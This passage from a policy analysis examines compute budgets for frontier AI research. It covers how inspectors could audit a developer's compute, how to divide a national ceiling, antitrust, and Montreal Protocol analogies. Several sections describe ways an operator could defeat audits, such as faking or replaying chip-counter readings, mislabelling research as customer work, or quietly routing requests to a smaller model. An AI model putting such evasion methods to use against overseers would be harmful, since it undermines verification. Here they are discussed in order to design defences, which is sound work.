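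The regulator can avoid much of the sampling by making the developer declare every job. The developer then adds up the computation, and the inspector picks random chips at random moments and compares their work with the declaration. One clear mismatch is enough to show a violation. If the developer hides 10^26 FLOP of research, which is 0.8 percent of its fleet's yearly computation, about 380 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding some of it.

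This works only if each check gives a clear result. If the software wrongly flags 3 percent of innocent work, 380 checks will produce about a dozen false alarms and three real finds, and someone will have to investigate them all. If the developer has labelled its research as work for customers, the inspector also needs a way to find out who the customer was.

### Unaccounted compute

The declarations also have to cover everything the hardware did. Unaccounted compute is the gap between what a fleet could have computed in a period and what its verified records explain. If N chips with a peak speed of r can run at utilisation u for t seconds, then

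unaccounted compute = N × r × u × t − (the sum of the verified jobs).

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators use this kind of calculation to show that they had too little compute left over for a forbidden run. It rates the method's feasibility as medium and its preparation time as under a year. The figures can be fairly rough for this purpose. If the limit on a run is 10^26 FLOP and an operator can account for all but 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the remainder is too small for a forbidden run. Under a budget, however, that remainder could be research that should have counted towards the total.

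The least certain number in the formula is the utilisation, u. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and that there is no simple way to work it out from external measurements. For the example fleet, each percentage point of utilisation adds 3.15 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If a regulator knew only that utilisation was between 38 and 42 percent, its estimate of the total would be uncertain by 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in either direction, almost a third of the budget.

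Baker and colleagues offer three ways to address the problem. First, the inspector can count the hours each chip was active and assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently. Second, the inspector can estimate operations from electricity use, although the estimate depends on the chip's temperature, its clock speed and the kind of arithmetic it was doing. Third, the inspector can check whether the pattern of power use matches the pattern expected from the declared job. An operator might defeat this check by running the job in fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern.

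Assuming a level of efficiency is the simplest of these, but it can make an honest developer look guilty. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation takes about 56 million chip-hours. If the developer only manages 35 percent, the run takes 79 million, and more than 23 million of them are unexplained. A cheat could have used those hours for another 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, and perhaps pay them for it. That might work within one country, but rival states would probably be reluctant to tune each other's data centres.

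A developer can also hide compute by overstating how much its lawful work required. Suppose it reports that a large model answered all its customers' requests, but it secretly sent a tenth of them to a model half the size. If serving customers takes 70 percent of the example fleet, this frees about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP for research. Baker and colleagues warn that small customers might not notice the switch, so the regulator couldn't rely on them to confirm the developer's account.

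### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have kept yearly accounts for decades. The IAEA, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, expects plants that handle such material in bulk to take stock about once a year. It then calculates the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer should be zero but seldom is, because material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has some error. At a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the error is roughly 1 percent of the year's throughput. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, and the agency assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb.

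If that 1 percent is one standard deviation, the balance can't reliably reveal even an 80 kg theft. Detecting a diversion 95 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, requires the missing amount to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 260 kg. With the same percentage error in the example fleet's yearly total, the smallest excess a regulator could reliably detect would be about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the budget. An error as low as 1 percent would be an excellent result, because utilisation is hard to estimate from outside.

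Compute is harder to audit than plutonium in one respect. An inspector who doubts a plutonium account can weigh the material again at the end of the year, but may have no way to reconstruct a computation that nobody recorded at the time. Small errors in a compute account are less dangerous, though. A developer that exceeds a generous budget by 6 percent hasn't necessarily built anything alarming, whereas a few missing kilograms of plutonium could become a weapon.

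Along with the balance, the IAEA uses seals, cameras and surprise visits to check that nobody has moved material. A compute regulator would need equivalents, and the simplest is to control how much hardware a developer can use for research.

### Capping capacity instead

A limit on chips caps a developer's total compute without anyone having to classify individual jobs. At 40 percent utilisation, about 159,000 H100-equivalents can perform 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a developer with no more chips than that can exceed the budget only by raising utilisation. To rule that out even at full utilisation, the regulator would have to allow only 63,000. A power cap works similarly if the regulator also knows how many operations the chips perform per unit of electricity.

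The drawback is that the example developer would have to give up 84 percent of its fleet, including most of the chips that serve its customers. A regulator could avoid this by dividing the fleet. The developer would keep 159,000 chips at research sites for any use and put the other 841,000 in data centres modified so that they could run finished models but not train new ones. Inspectors would count the chips at the research sites and check that the modifications elsewhere were still in place.

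The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes modifications of this kind. Racks of AI chips are normally connected by a fast network, which carries updates to the model during training, and a slower one, which carries prompts and answers. Plan A would physically remove the fast network. Inspectors would also have to restrict the slower one, because it is fast enough for training. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second per rack, which is probably enough for text, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one full update of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights.

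Methods that need less communication weaken this restriction. When training the model Covenant-72B, its developers compressed the updates 146-fold, compared with 32-bit numbers, and sent them only once every 30 steps. If that worked for a trillion-weight model with ten-second steps, a rack would spend about 46 minutes sending data after every five minutes of computing. Training would be around ten times slower, which is a serious handicap but would not make it impossible. Nobody has shown that the method works at that scale, so the real slowdown could be much greater.

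Regularly wiping the racks' memory would help, because a training run has to store its progress and a wipe would erase it. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a verified wipe took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A developer could also use inference-only sites to generate synthetic data for its research sites, so someone would still have to check where the inference sites' outputs went.

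### Tools for filling in the account

Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could work largely independently: security features on the chip, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI with a combination of these layers, but that operators will be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The table gives a rough assessment of the main tools for a compute account, including some outside the six layers.

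| Tool | What it adds | Readiness | Cost and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | The number and speed of chips | Practical for new chips, patchy for old ones | Fairly cheap; reveals the size of the fleet |
| Power meters | Hours of use and a rough estimate of operations | Meters exist, but the estimates need research | Cheap per building, costly per chip; reveals little |
| Counters on the chip | How busy each chip was | Built into Nvidia chips, but open to tampering | Almost free; reveals little |
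| Network taps | A record of what went in and out | Early designs | New hardware; data needs strong protection |
| Recomputation | Whether a sampled job was as declared | Promising for inference, harder for training | Needs a secure cluster with access to models and data |
| Inference-only sites | Chips that need no record of training | Early tests | May slow some services; reveals little |
| Embedded auditors | Who ordered the work and why | Begun at Anthropic | Mostly salaries; reveals a great deal |
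| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false labels | Ready to use | Cheap; could expose trade secrets |

Physical measurements are most useful for showing how long the chips were busy. Baker and colleagues think electricity meters on each server's power supply, protected by cameras and tamper-evident seals, could count chip-hours. Measuring individual chips more precisely might require redesigning the servers.

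Who owns the instrument also matters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the operator's own software reads the counters on a chip, so an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from an approved job while running a hidden one. The study instead tested a probe that belongs to the inspector and measures the current flowing to a single chip. A building's power meter can also be outside the operator's control, but Kimpson and colleagues stress that theirs detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself. Other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it, and the rhythm is little help in estimating how many FLOP to count against the budget.

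A network tap records what passes between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) requires such a device to capture all the traffic, since an operator could otherwise send out the results of undeclared work, and to handle millions of packets a second without slowing the service much. The inspector must also be unable to use it to steal secrets. Fingerprints help because the inspector can use them later to check that the data the developer hands over is the original, without having kept a copy.

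With those records, the inspector can rerun randomly chosen jobs on a secure computer. If the output differs from the record, the developer may have used another model or done something else. This check could catch the developer that secretly switched its customers to a smaller model. It only works if other machines can reproduce the results, and small rounding differences often prevent that. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting language-model outputs exactly on several generations of Nvidia chips, without changing the low-level code that usually causes these differences.

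Training is harder to repeat. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed, and the fixes can add overhead. Its method instead compares the size and direction of the weight adjustments, and tolerates the differences that arise between machines even when the training is honest. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers outsourced fine-tuning, seals a record of each step, groups the steps by what the records show, and reduces the work by replaying only a random sample from within the groups. Both methods check whether training happened as declared, so a regulator would still have to add up the declared jobs and look for undeclared ones.

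Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the prompts and answers for a month would add only around 0.01 percent to the cost of generating them. Privacy is a bigger concern, since the records could include medical questions or state secrets. To limit this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest storing the records briefly, or keeping only a sample that the inspector picks blindly from the fingerprints.

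### Auditors and whistleblowers

Even perfect recomputation can't show whether an answer went to a paying customer or to the developer's own research team. The AI Futures Project would have auditors with access like a privileged employee's check that the work a company claims to do for customers really is for customers, and that the company isn't training on the results.

Anthropic began something like this in October 2026, when it gave six people from METR company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In a September essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised evaluators who could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier,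 Part 2* (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal law.

METR's team assesses risks and safety practices rather than certifying a compute total. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions to what staff may share with the team: customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. A compute auditor would need at least some customer data to confirm that external inference is external, and would need to know how many weights a model uses per token to convert its output into FLOP. An agreement on compute audits would therefore have to cover access to that customer data and architectural detail.

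The blogger thezvi complains more broadly that AI companies haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell is an outsider commenting in the trade press, but his point is hard to dispute if auditors have to read everything. Random checks would make the task more manageable. In the earlier example, each of six auditors would do about 63 of the 380 yearly checks, though investigating one doubtful label might take weeks.

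The public would mostly have to trust the auditors' result. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defends them partly because the details could help competitors go faster. Compute auditors could publish less, perhaps only the charged total and its margin of error. That might satisfy a domestic regulator, but a rival government would want to choose some of the auditors.

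Whistleblowers are better at exposing a deliberate fraud than at finding arithmetic mistakes. A secret training run needs researchers, managers and data-centre staff, any of whom might report it, but few employees would notice that their company had gone 6 percent over its compute budget. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement that would make staff more useful for checking a whole account. Employees would review the company's declarations about their own projects, on a computer that both sides supervised, and could then tell the inspector privately if something was wrong.

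The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce its compute shares if the penalties were harsh. Baker and colleagues are less sure, since the method depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Rewards for whistleblowers could also tempt employees to make false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the claim.

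### Whether a full account is affordable

In the optimistic case, the companies already keep most of the necessary records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says frontier developers probably track their compute meticulously, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months before a large pretraining run. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. Only a handful of developers would come near the budget, and auditing them would cost little compared with what they spend. A hundred auditors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, while Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026.

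This case is more persuasive about money than about accuracy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* itself says that the main difficulty is sorting compute by use. A billing record shows which team used the chips and for how long, and the team's label for the work may be accurate today because nobody gains by falsifying it. Once research counts against a budget and customer service doesn't, every engineer who submits a research job has a reason to label it customer service.

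A regulator could allow for this by setting the budget a little lower and publishing a tolerance. It might treat an unexplained gap of up to 5 percent of the budget as measurement error, investigate anything larger, and count whatever the developer still couldn't explain against the budget. Developers would soon learn to use the 5 percent (10^26 FLOP in the example), so the budget would have to remain acceptable with that amount added. Current methods might not be able to measure a gap that small, so at first the regulator would probably have to accept a wider tolerance or put research on separate, capped hardware.

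The preparation needed depends on who has to believe the account. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start limiting its own companies with essentially no further preparation, because a government can compel testimony, send in auditors and punish lies. The United States and China could not count on each other's courts or employees, so they would depend much more on sensors, taps and secure computers that engineers have yet to build or test properly. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to start preparing verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

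## Effects on research, commerce and competition

A per-run threshold leaves a developer free to do as many small experiments as it can afford. Under a compute budget, every experiment uses allowance that could have gone into the next model. An experiment of 10^24 FLOP takes only one two-thousandth of the example developer's allowance of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, but developers do many experiments. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its spending on research and development (R&D) compute, so a company with a similar split couldn't halve its R&D compute by shrinking final runs alone. It would also have to give up some research, and would discover fewer of the methods that reduce the compute needed to train later models.

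### How much compute discoveries need

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining improvements that went into two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he added up the operations used to train all the models for the original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could test them with a few passes through a model instead of training one.

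Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various caps. About half took no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The two kinds of cap would stop different work, though. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, took almost no operations but used a cluster equal to about 50 H100s, so a limit of eight H100s would have ruled it out even though a cap on operations would have allowed it.

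One cap Barnett describes is a budget that resets, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. Over a year, the example developer's budget is more than 160,000 times that. But Barnett compares each cap with one innovation at a time, and a yearly budget has to cover everything a developer tries. His figures also leave out failed attempts and most of the larger experiments that confirm a method works at scale. These omissions may explain much of the gap between his small totals and the billions of dollars OpenAI spends on research compute.

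The compute used per innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the example budget would cover 2,000 projects of that size. If 19 out of 20 failed, the developer would get 100 useful results and have no compute left for its next model.

There is also evidence that the value of a discovery depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the compute available. Researchers limited to small experiments might see little benefit from such a method and abandon it. Barnett adds that they would adapt to scarce compute by testing at smaller scales, stopping weak experiments sooner and looking for methods that suit small models. Those methods would be a problem for a regulator because they also help anyone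 with a hidden cluster.

A moderate budget would probably slow algorithmic progress proportionally less than it cut compute, since developers would drop their least promising experiments first. A very tight budget could slow progress much more, but Barnett's study can't show how much, because it covers a period when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute.

### How much time a limit might buy

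The AI Futures Project has modelled the effect of its floors for external inference and published safety research. The modelled floors begin when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. The group treats the floors as leaving a tenth of a company's compute for capabilities, counting the capability gains it expects from the safety work. The baseline has no floors and uses the median assumptions of either Kokotajlo or his colleague Eli Lifland.

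This forecast depends on a guess about how fast AI systems would improve their successors with a tenth of a company's compute, which nobody has observed. The group's objection that a constant share adds most of its delay while AI is still weak depends less on the exact numbers. Suppose that without a limit AI would take 12 months to reach one level and then two months to reach the next, because AI systems would be doing more of the research. If the limit tripled both times, it would add 24 months to the first stage and only four to the second, when the group thinks the danger is greatest.

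The group's proposal to allow only older models in AI research has the opposite pattern. A nine-month wait has little effect while models improve slowly, but it delays every generation when several could otherwise follow one another within nine months. Starting either policy early gives more time before Automated Coder and less after it. The team's median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

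In August the group regarded limits on risk as the best system in the long run. By December, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, preferred caps on R&D compute to rules that block models at certain capability levels until safety improves. He linked to a post arguing that this isn't the time for limits based on safety assessments, and he thinks regulators can't avoid contested judgement calls with the present science of risk assessment. The objection about timing still stands, but whether auditors can check a limit may matter more than whether it is well timed.

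### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces one paragraph of his essay, in which he says the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

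In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledges that the company continued smaller-scale research, which would make up for some of the delay but not all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Lifland's model suggests that this research would make up for nearly all of the delay. He estimates that the postponement pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The two men are partly measuring different things, since Amodei is describing Anthropic's position against its competitors, which could suffer from a late model even if the company's research hardly slowed.

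Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on more capable ones. If Anthropic kept to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later in Lifland's model, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

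A compute budget would have limited the experiments as well as the large run, but it wouldn't necessarily have delayed the run, because a developer with enough allowance could have started in November. Under a calendar-year budget, delaying the run until January might even help the developer. The whole run would count against the new year's allowance, and the developer could use what remained of the old year's allowance on experiments.

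Outsiders also can't tell what Anthropic did with the chips. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have used the time for post-training anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An auditor with access to the company's compute accounts could settle the commenter's question by comparing the compute used for post-training before and during the delay.

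### Revenue, idle chips and customers

If external inference is exempt, a budget needn't take any existing product away from customers. Rodriguez (2026) stresses in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that people could go on using today's chatbots, and businesses could go on finding new uses for them, even if companies stopped developing anything more powerful. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that present systems could support years of innovation and growth if more data centres were built.

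The example developer used 30 percent of its fleet for training and research before the budget and may now use about 16 percent, so it has to find another use for roughly 140,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that capacity is worth about $2.5 billion a year. The developer could use it to serve more customers or rent it to other companies, but if demand were weak, it would have to lower its prices or leave chips idle.

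The adjustment would be larger for a company that does more research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use and at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers. If a budget cut the first amount by three quarters, the company would have to find another use for $4.4 billion of compute every six months. Moving it all to customers would nearly triple the compute that serves them. Customers would get lower prices and shorter waits, while investors who had paid for the chips hoping for a better model might lose money.

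If external inference counted toward the budget and the example developer spread its allowance over the year, 84 percent of its fleet's capacity would stand idle, which is worth $14.7 billion at the same rental price. Research and customers would share the remaining 16 percent, so each experiment would leave less capacity for customers. The developer would probably raise its prices and keep only its most profitable customers. This conflicts with one of the Institute for Progress's tests for a good policy, quoted in Noahpinion, which is that it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally speed it up.

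Even if a compute budget exempts inference, waiting for better models still does harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some patients would die because of a slowdown. He argues for slower progress anyway, because he thinks work on preventing the risks needs time to catch up.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how investors would value a budget. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the company announced the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had also released new models three weeks earlier, so it still had new products to sell, which a company under a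 tight budget for several years would lack.

### Dividing a national ceiling

A state with a national ceiling has to decide how much compute each developer gets. Suppose that last year a large developer used 48 lots of 10^26 FLOP, small developer A used 9 and small developer B used 3, and that the new ceiling is 30 lots, half their total.

Each developer would use its first lots for the most valuable work, so it would buy fewer as the price rose. Suppose that at a price of p million dollars per lot, on top of the ordinary cost of the computing, they would buy

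48 − 0.4p (large), 9 − 0.15p (A) and 3 − 0.05p (B).

Together they want 60 − 0.6p lots, where p is the price per lot in millions of dollars, so at $50 million they want 30. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, using one lot takes about $140 million of chip time, so a $50 million permit would add just over a third to that cost.

The table compares four ways to divide the ceiling. The last column gives the value developers lose by cutting their use. A developer that gives up c lots loses c²/(2s) million dollars, where s is the number of lots its demand falls by for each million-dollar rise in the price. The loss excludes payments for permits, which only move money between the developers and the state.

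| Method | Large | A | B | Unused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use, no trading | 24 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | $810 million |
| Equal shares, no trading | 10 | 9 | 3 | 8 | $1,805 million |
| Auction or free trading | 28 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $750 million |
| Trading, with at most 20 lots each | 20 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | $990 million |

Division by past use cuts every developer's compute by half. It is probably the easiest method to pass into law, because the companies with the most to lose keep the largest allowances, but a new company gets nothing. Developers that see the rule coming also have a reason to use more compute in the year that sets their shares. If B had used one more lot last year, its allowance would have risen from 1.5 lots to almost 2, with most of the increase taken from the large developer's allowance. The state could prevent this by choosing a base year that ended before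 anyone proposed the ceiling.

Equal shares would give each developer 10 lots. The small developers couldn't use all of theirs, while the large one would have to cut its use by nearly four fifths. Without trading, 8 lots would go unused. That would be a waste if the state chose 30 lots as an acceptable total, although a state that mainly wants to slow the leader might not mind.

In an auction, the state would sell all 30 lots at $50 million each and collect $1.5 billion, which it could spend on a public pool of computing or on auditors. Any newcomer with enough money could bid. The state could also tell from the price how tight its ceiling was.

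Trading lowers the total loss because developers value their last lot differently. After a division by past use, the large developer would pay up to $60 million for one more lot, while A and B would each lose only about $30 million by giving one up. A sale at $50 million would leave both sides better off without changing the total compute, and they would keep trading until the large developer had 28 lots. In this simple market, the starting division affects how much the large developer pays but not how much compute each developer ends up with. If they started with equal shares, the large developer would still end up with 28 lots, but it would pay its rivals $900 million instead of $200 million.

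The drawback is that one developer ends up with nearly all the compute. Its share rises from 80 percent of all use before the ceiling to 93 percent after trading, and it could put 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP into a single model, compared with at most 10^27 under equal shares without trading. The small developers receive money, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* intends, but they stop doing much research of their own. A developer's willingness to pay depends on the profit it expects and how much money it can raise, so it is a poor measure of safety. A rich company might also buy lots only to keep them from its rivals.

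Limiting each developer's holdings to 20 lots would lower the price to $10 million and let A and B keep most of their research. The total loss would be $240 million higher than with free trading, which is the cost of keeping three developers in business instead of one. A strict limit wastes some of the allowance. If the limit were 15 lots, A and B together couldn't use all of the other 15, even at a price of zero.

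An auction with a limit on holdings seems better than the other methods if the state wants both a low cost and several competitors. The state should also set a per-run limit, because a developer with 20 lots could still train one very large model. The permits in Plan A could raise the same question of concentration on a larger scale, since they would also cover robots and new chips.

### Agreements among companies

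Companies might try to agree on budgets themselves before a government acts. Each has a reason to want this, because a company that holds back alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Pachocki's proposal for common limits, reported in The Business Times, also depends on developers committing together.

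In the United States, such an agreement could break antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

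The choice between these tests would probably decide the case. If a court saw an agreement on compute as a plain limit on output, safety arguments would probably not save it. A compute budget resembles such a limit. If three competitors each promised to use no more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, they would be setting quotas on the main input to their future products, and each would save a lot of money by competing less. They could reply that compute isn't output and that customers would still get as many answers as they wanted, but the Sherman Act can also apply to agreements that slow innovation.

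Holland & Knight distinguishes between companies agreeing to slow capability development together and companies agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A court would view the second agreement more favorably, but that agreement wouldn't cap anyone's compute, as a budget must.

Most of the remedies proposed in 2026 involve the government. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and in a footnote he mentioned mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Holland & Knight says that existing protections, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly cover such agreements, and that Congress might have to write a new safe harbour. A company avoids the antitrust problem when it acts alone, as Anthropic did when it brought in evaluators and delayed its run.

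A narrow safe harbour for compute budgets might protect only an agreement on total R&D compute that the companies had filed with the government, and expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. An independent auditor would collect each company's figures so that competitors wouldn't learn one another's plans, and the companies would not be allowed to discuss prices or customers. Holland & Knight also lists risks outside antitrust, including trade secrets and directors' duties to shareholders, and a narrow safe harbour would leave most of those in place.

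A budget that the state imposes by law is much less exposed to challenge under competition law, because each company is obeying a rule rather than making a deal with its rivals. The state would have to divide the ceiling itself, because if it left the three developers in the example to agree on their shares, they would again be setting quotas for one another.

### Foreign rivals and newcomers

A limit in one country also changes its position relative to others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that restrictions on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. If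 a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its compute falls behind by about a third of a step. Another is that Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

Barnett thinks that rival states probably already have enough hardware for their current algorithmic research, so export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much. If American developers cut their experiments to stay within a compute budget and Chinese developers didn't, the Americans could lose some of their advantage in methods as well as in compute. ChinaTalk, however, expects the loss of revenue to Chinese companies to be smaller than people fear, since they wouldn't necessarily gain what American companies gave up.

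The usual domestic complaint is that regulation protects the companies already ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made this complaint about Amodei's proposed legislation. He argued that rules for frontier laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let the incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in line. Le Pogam has an interest in the outcome, but researchers who support regulating compute have raised a similar concern. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* summarises a 2024 paper, with some authors at OpenAI, which warned that corporations might try to use the state's power over compute for their own ends.

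Parts of this objection are stronger against budgets than against run limits. If officials divide a ceiling in proportion to past use, they add a legal advantage to the one incumbents already have in the market. The incumbents also did years of experiments that never counted against any budget. A newcomer would have to use its allowance to learn what they already know, whereas under a run limit its experiments would not count against a total. Barnett's study suggests that this handicap is modest for published methods, many of which took very little compute to develop. It could be much larger for methods that companies keep secret.

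Run limits can protect incumbents too. If a state banned new runs above 10^26 FLOP, a company that had already trained a model with 10^27 could go on selling it, but no newcomer could lawfully train one with as much compute. Under a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, a newcomer that raised the money could train such a model in its first year. An equal budget for every developer also restrains the largest first and may not affect small ones. How much either kind of limit favours incumbents therefore depends largely on how high the state sets it and who gets the allowances.

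A state could reduce the advantage by reserving part of its ceiling for companies that have never held an allowance. A tenth of the ceiling in the example would be 3 lots, enough for one newcomer to train a model at three times the American threshold, or for three newcomers to train one model each at the threshold.

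## The Montreal Protocol's national quotas

The Montreal Protocol has set yearly national limits since 1989. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It mainly restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies then used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Each state has one ceiling on its yearly production and another on its yearly consumption, but the treaty doesn't limit the size of a factory or a batch. This makes it probably the closest working model for a national ceiling on compute.

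### A national account

A tonne of one chemical can do ten times as much damage as a tonne of another, so the treaty needs a common unit. It gives each chemical a weight, called its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11, used mostly in foam, has a weight of 1.0. CFC-113 has 0.8, and halon-1301, a gas for putting out fires, has 10. Under the rule in UNEP's *Article 3* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), a state multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by the weight and adds up the results within a group of similar chemicals. If it makes m₁ tonnes of a chemical with weight w₁, m₂ tonnes of one with weight w₂, and so on, then

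calculated production = m₁ × w₁ + m₂ × w₂ + … + mₙ × wₙ.

The state does the same for imports and exports, and then works out

calculated consumption = production + imports − exports.

The table shows an invented state's account. The first four rows are in ordinary tonnes and the last two in weighted tonnes. By 1994 the treaty allowed a developed country a quarter of its 1986 levels.

| Entry | 1986 | 1994 | 1994, after a shift |
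|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 produced (weight 1.0) | 10,000 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| CFC-113 produced (weight 0.8) | 5,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| CFC-12 imported (weight 1.0) | 2,000 | 250 | 250 |
| CFC-11 exported (weight 1.0) | 3,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Calculated production | 14,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Calculated consumption | 13,000 | 3,250 | 3,250 |

In the last column, the state makes 400 fewer tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 more tonnes of CFC-113. Its total production rises by 100 tonnes, but its calculated level stays the same. The treaty lets a state choose which CFCs to make within its limit, much as a compute budget lets a developer choose how to divide its FLOP among runs.

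States can't shift production between groups, however. Halons are in a separate group from these CFCs, so the state couldn't give up 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to make 100 tonnes of halon-1301, even though the two would do equal damage to the ozone layer. A compute treaty could use similar groups, for instance to stop a state from moving its general allowance into models trained on biological data.

"Consumption" under the Protocol measures supply rather than use. A tonne of CFC-11 counts in the year a factory makes it, even if it then sits in a warehouse. The definition also excludes chemicals inside finished goods, so a state that imports a refrigerator containing CFC-12 records no consumption of it, because the chemical has already counted in the country that filled the refrigerator. This is the same choice as excluding upstream compute from a developer's budget when the developer builds on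 someone else's model.

### Baselines and cuts

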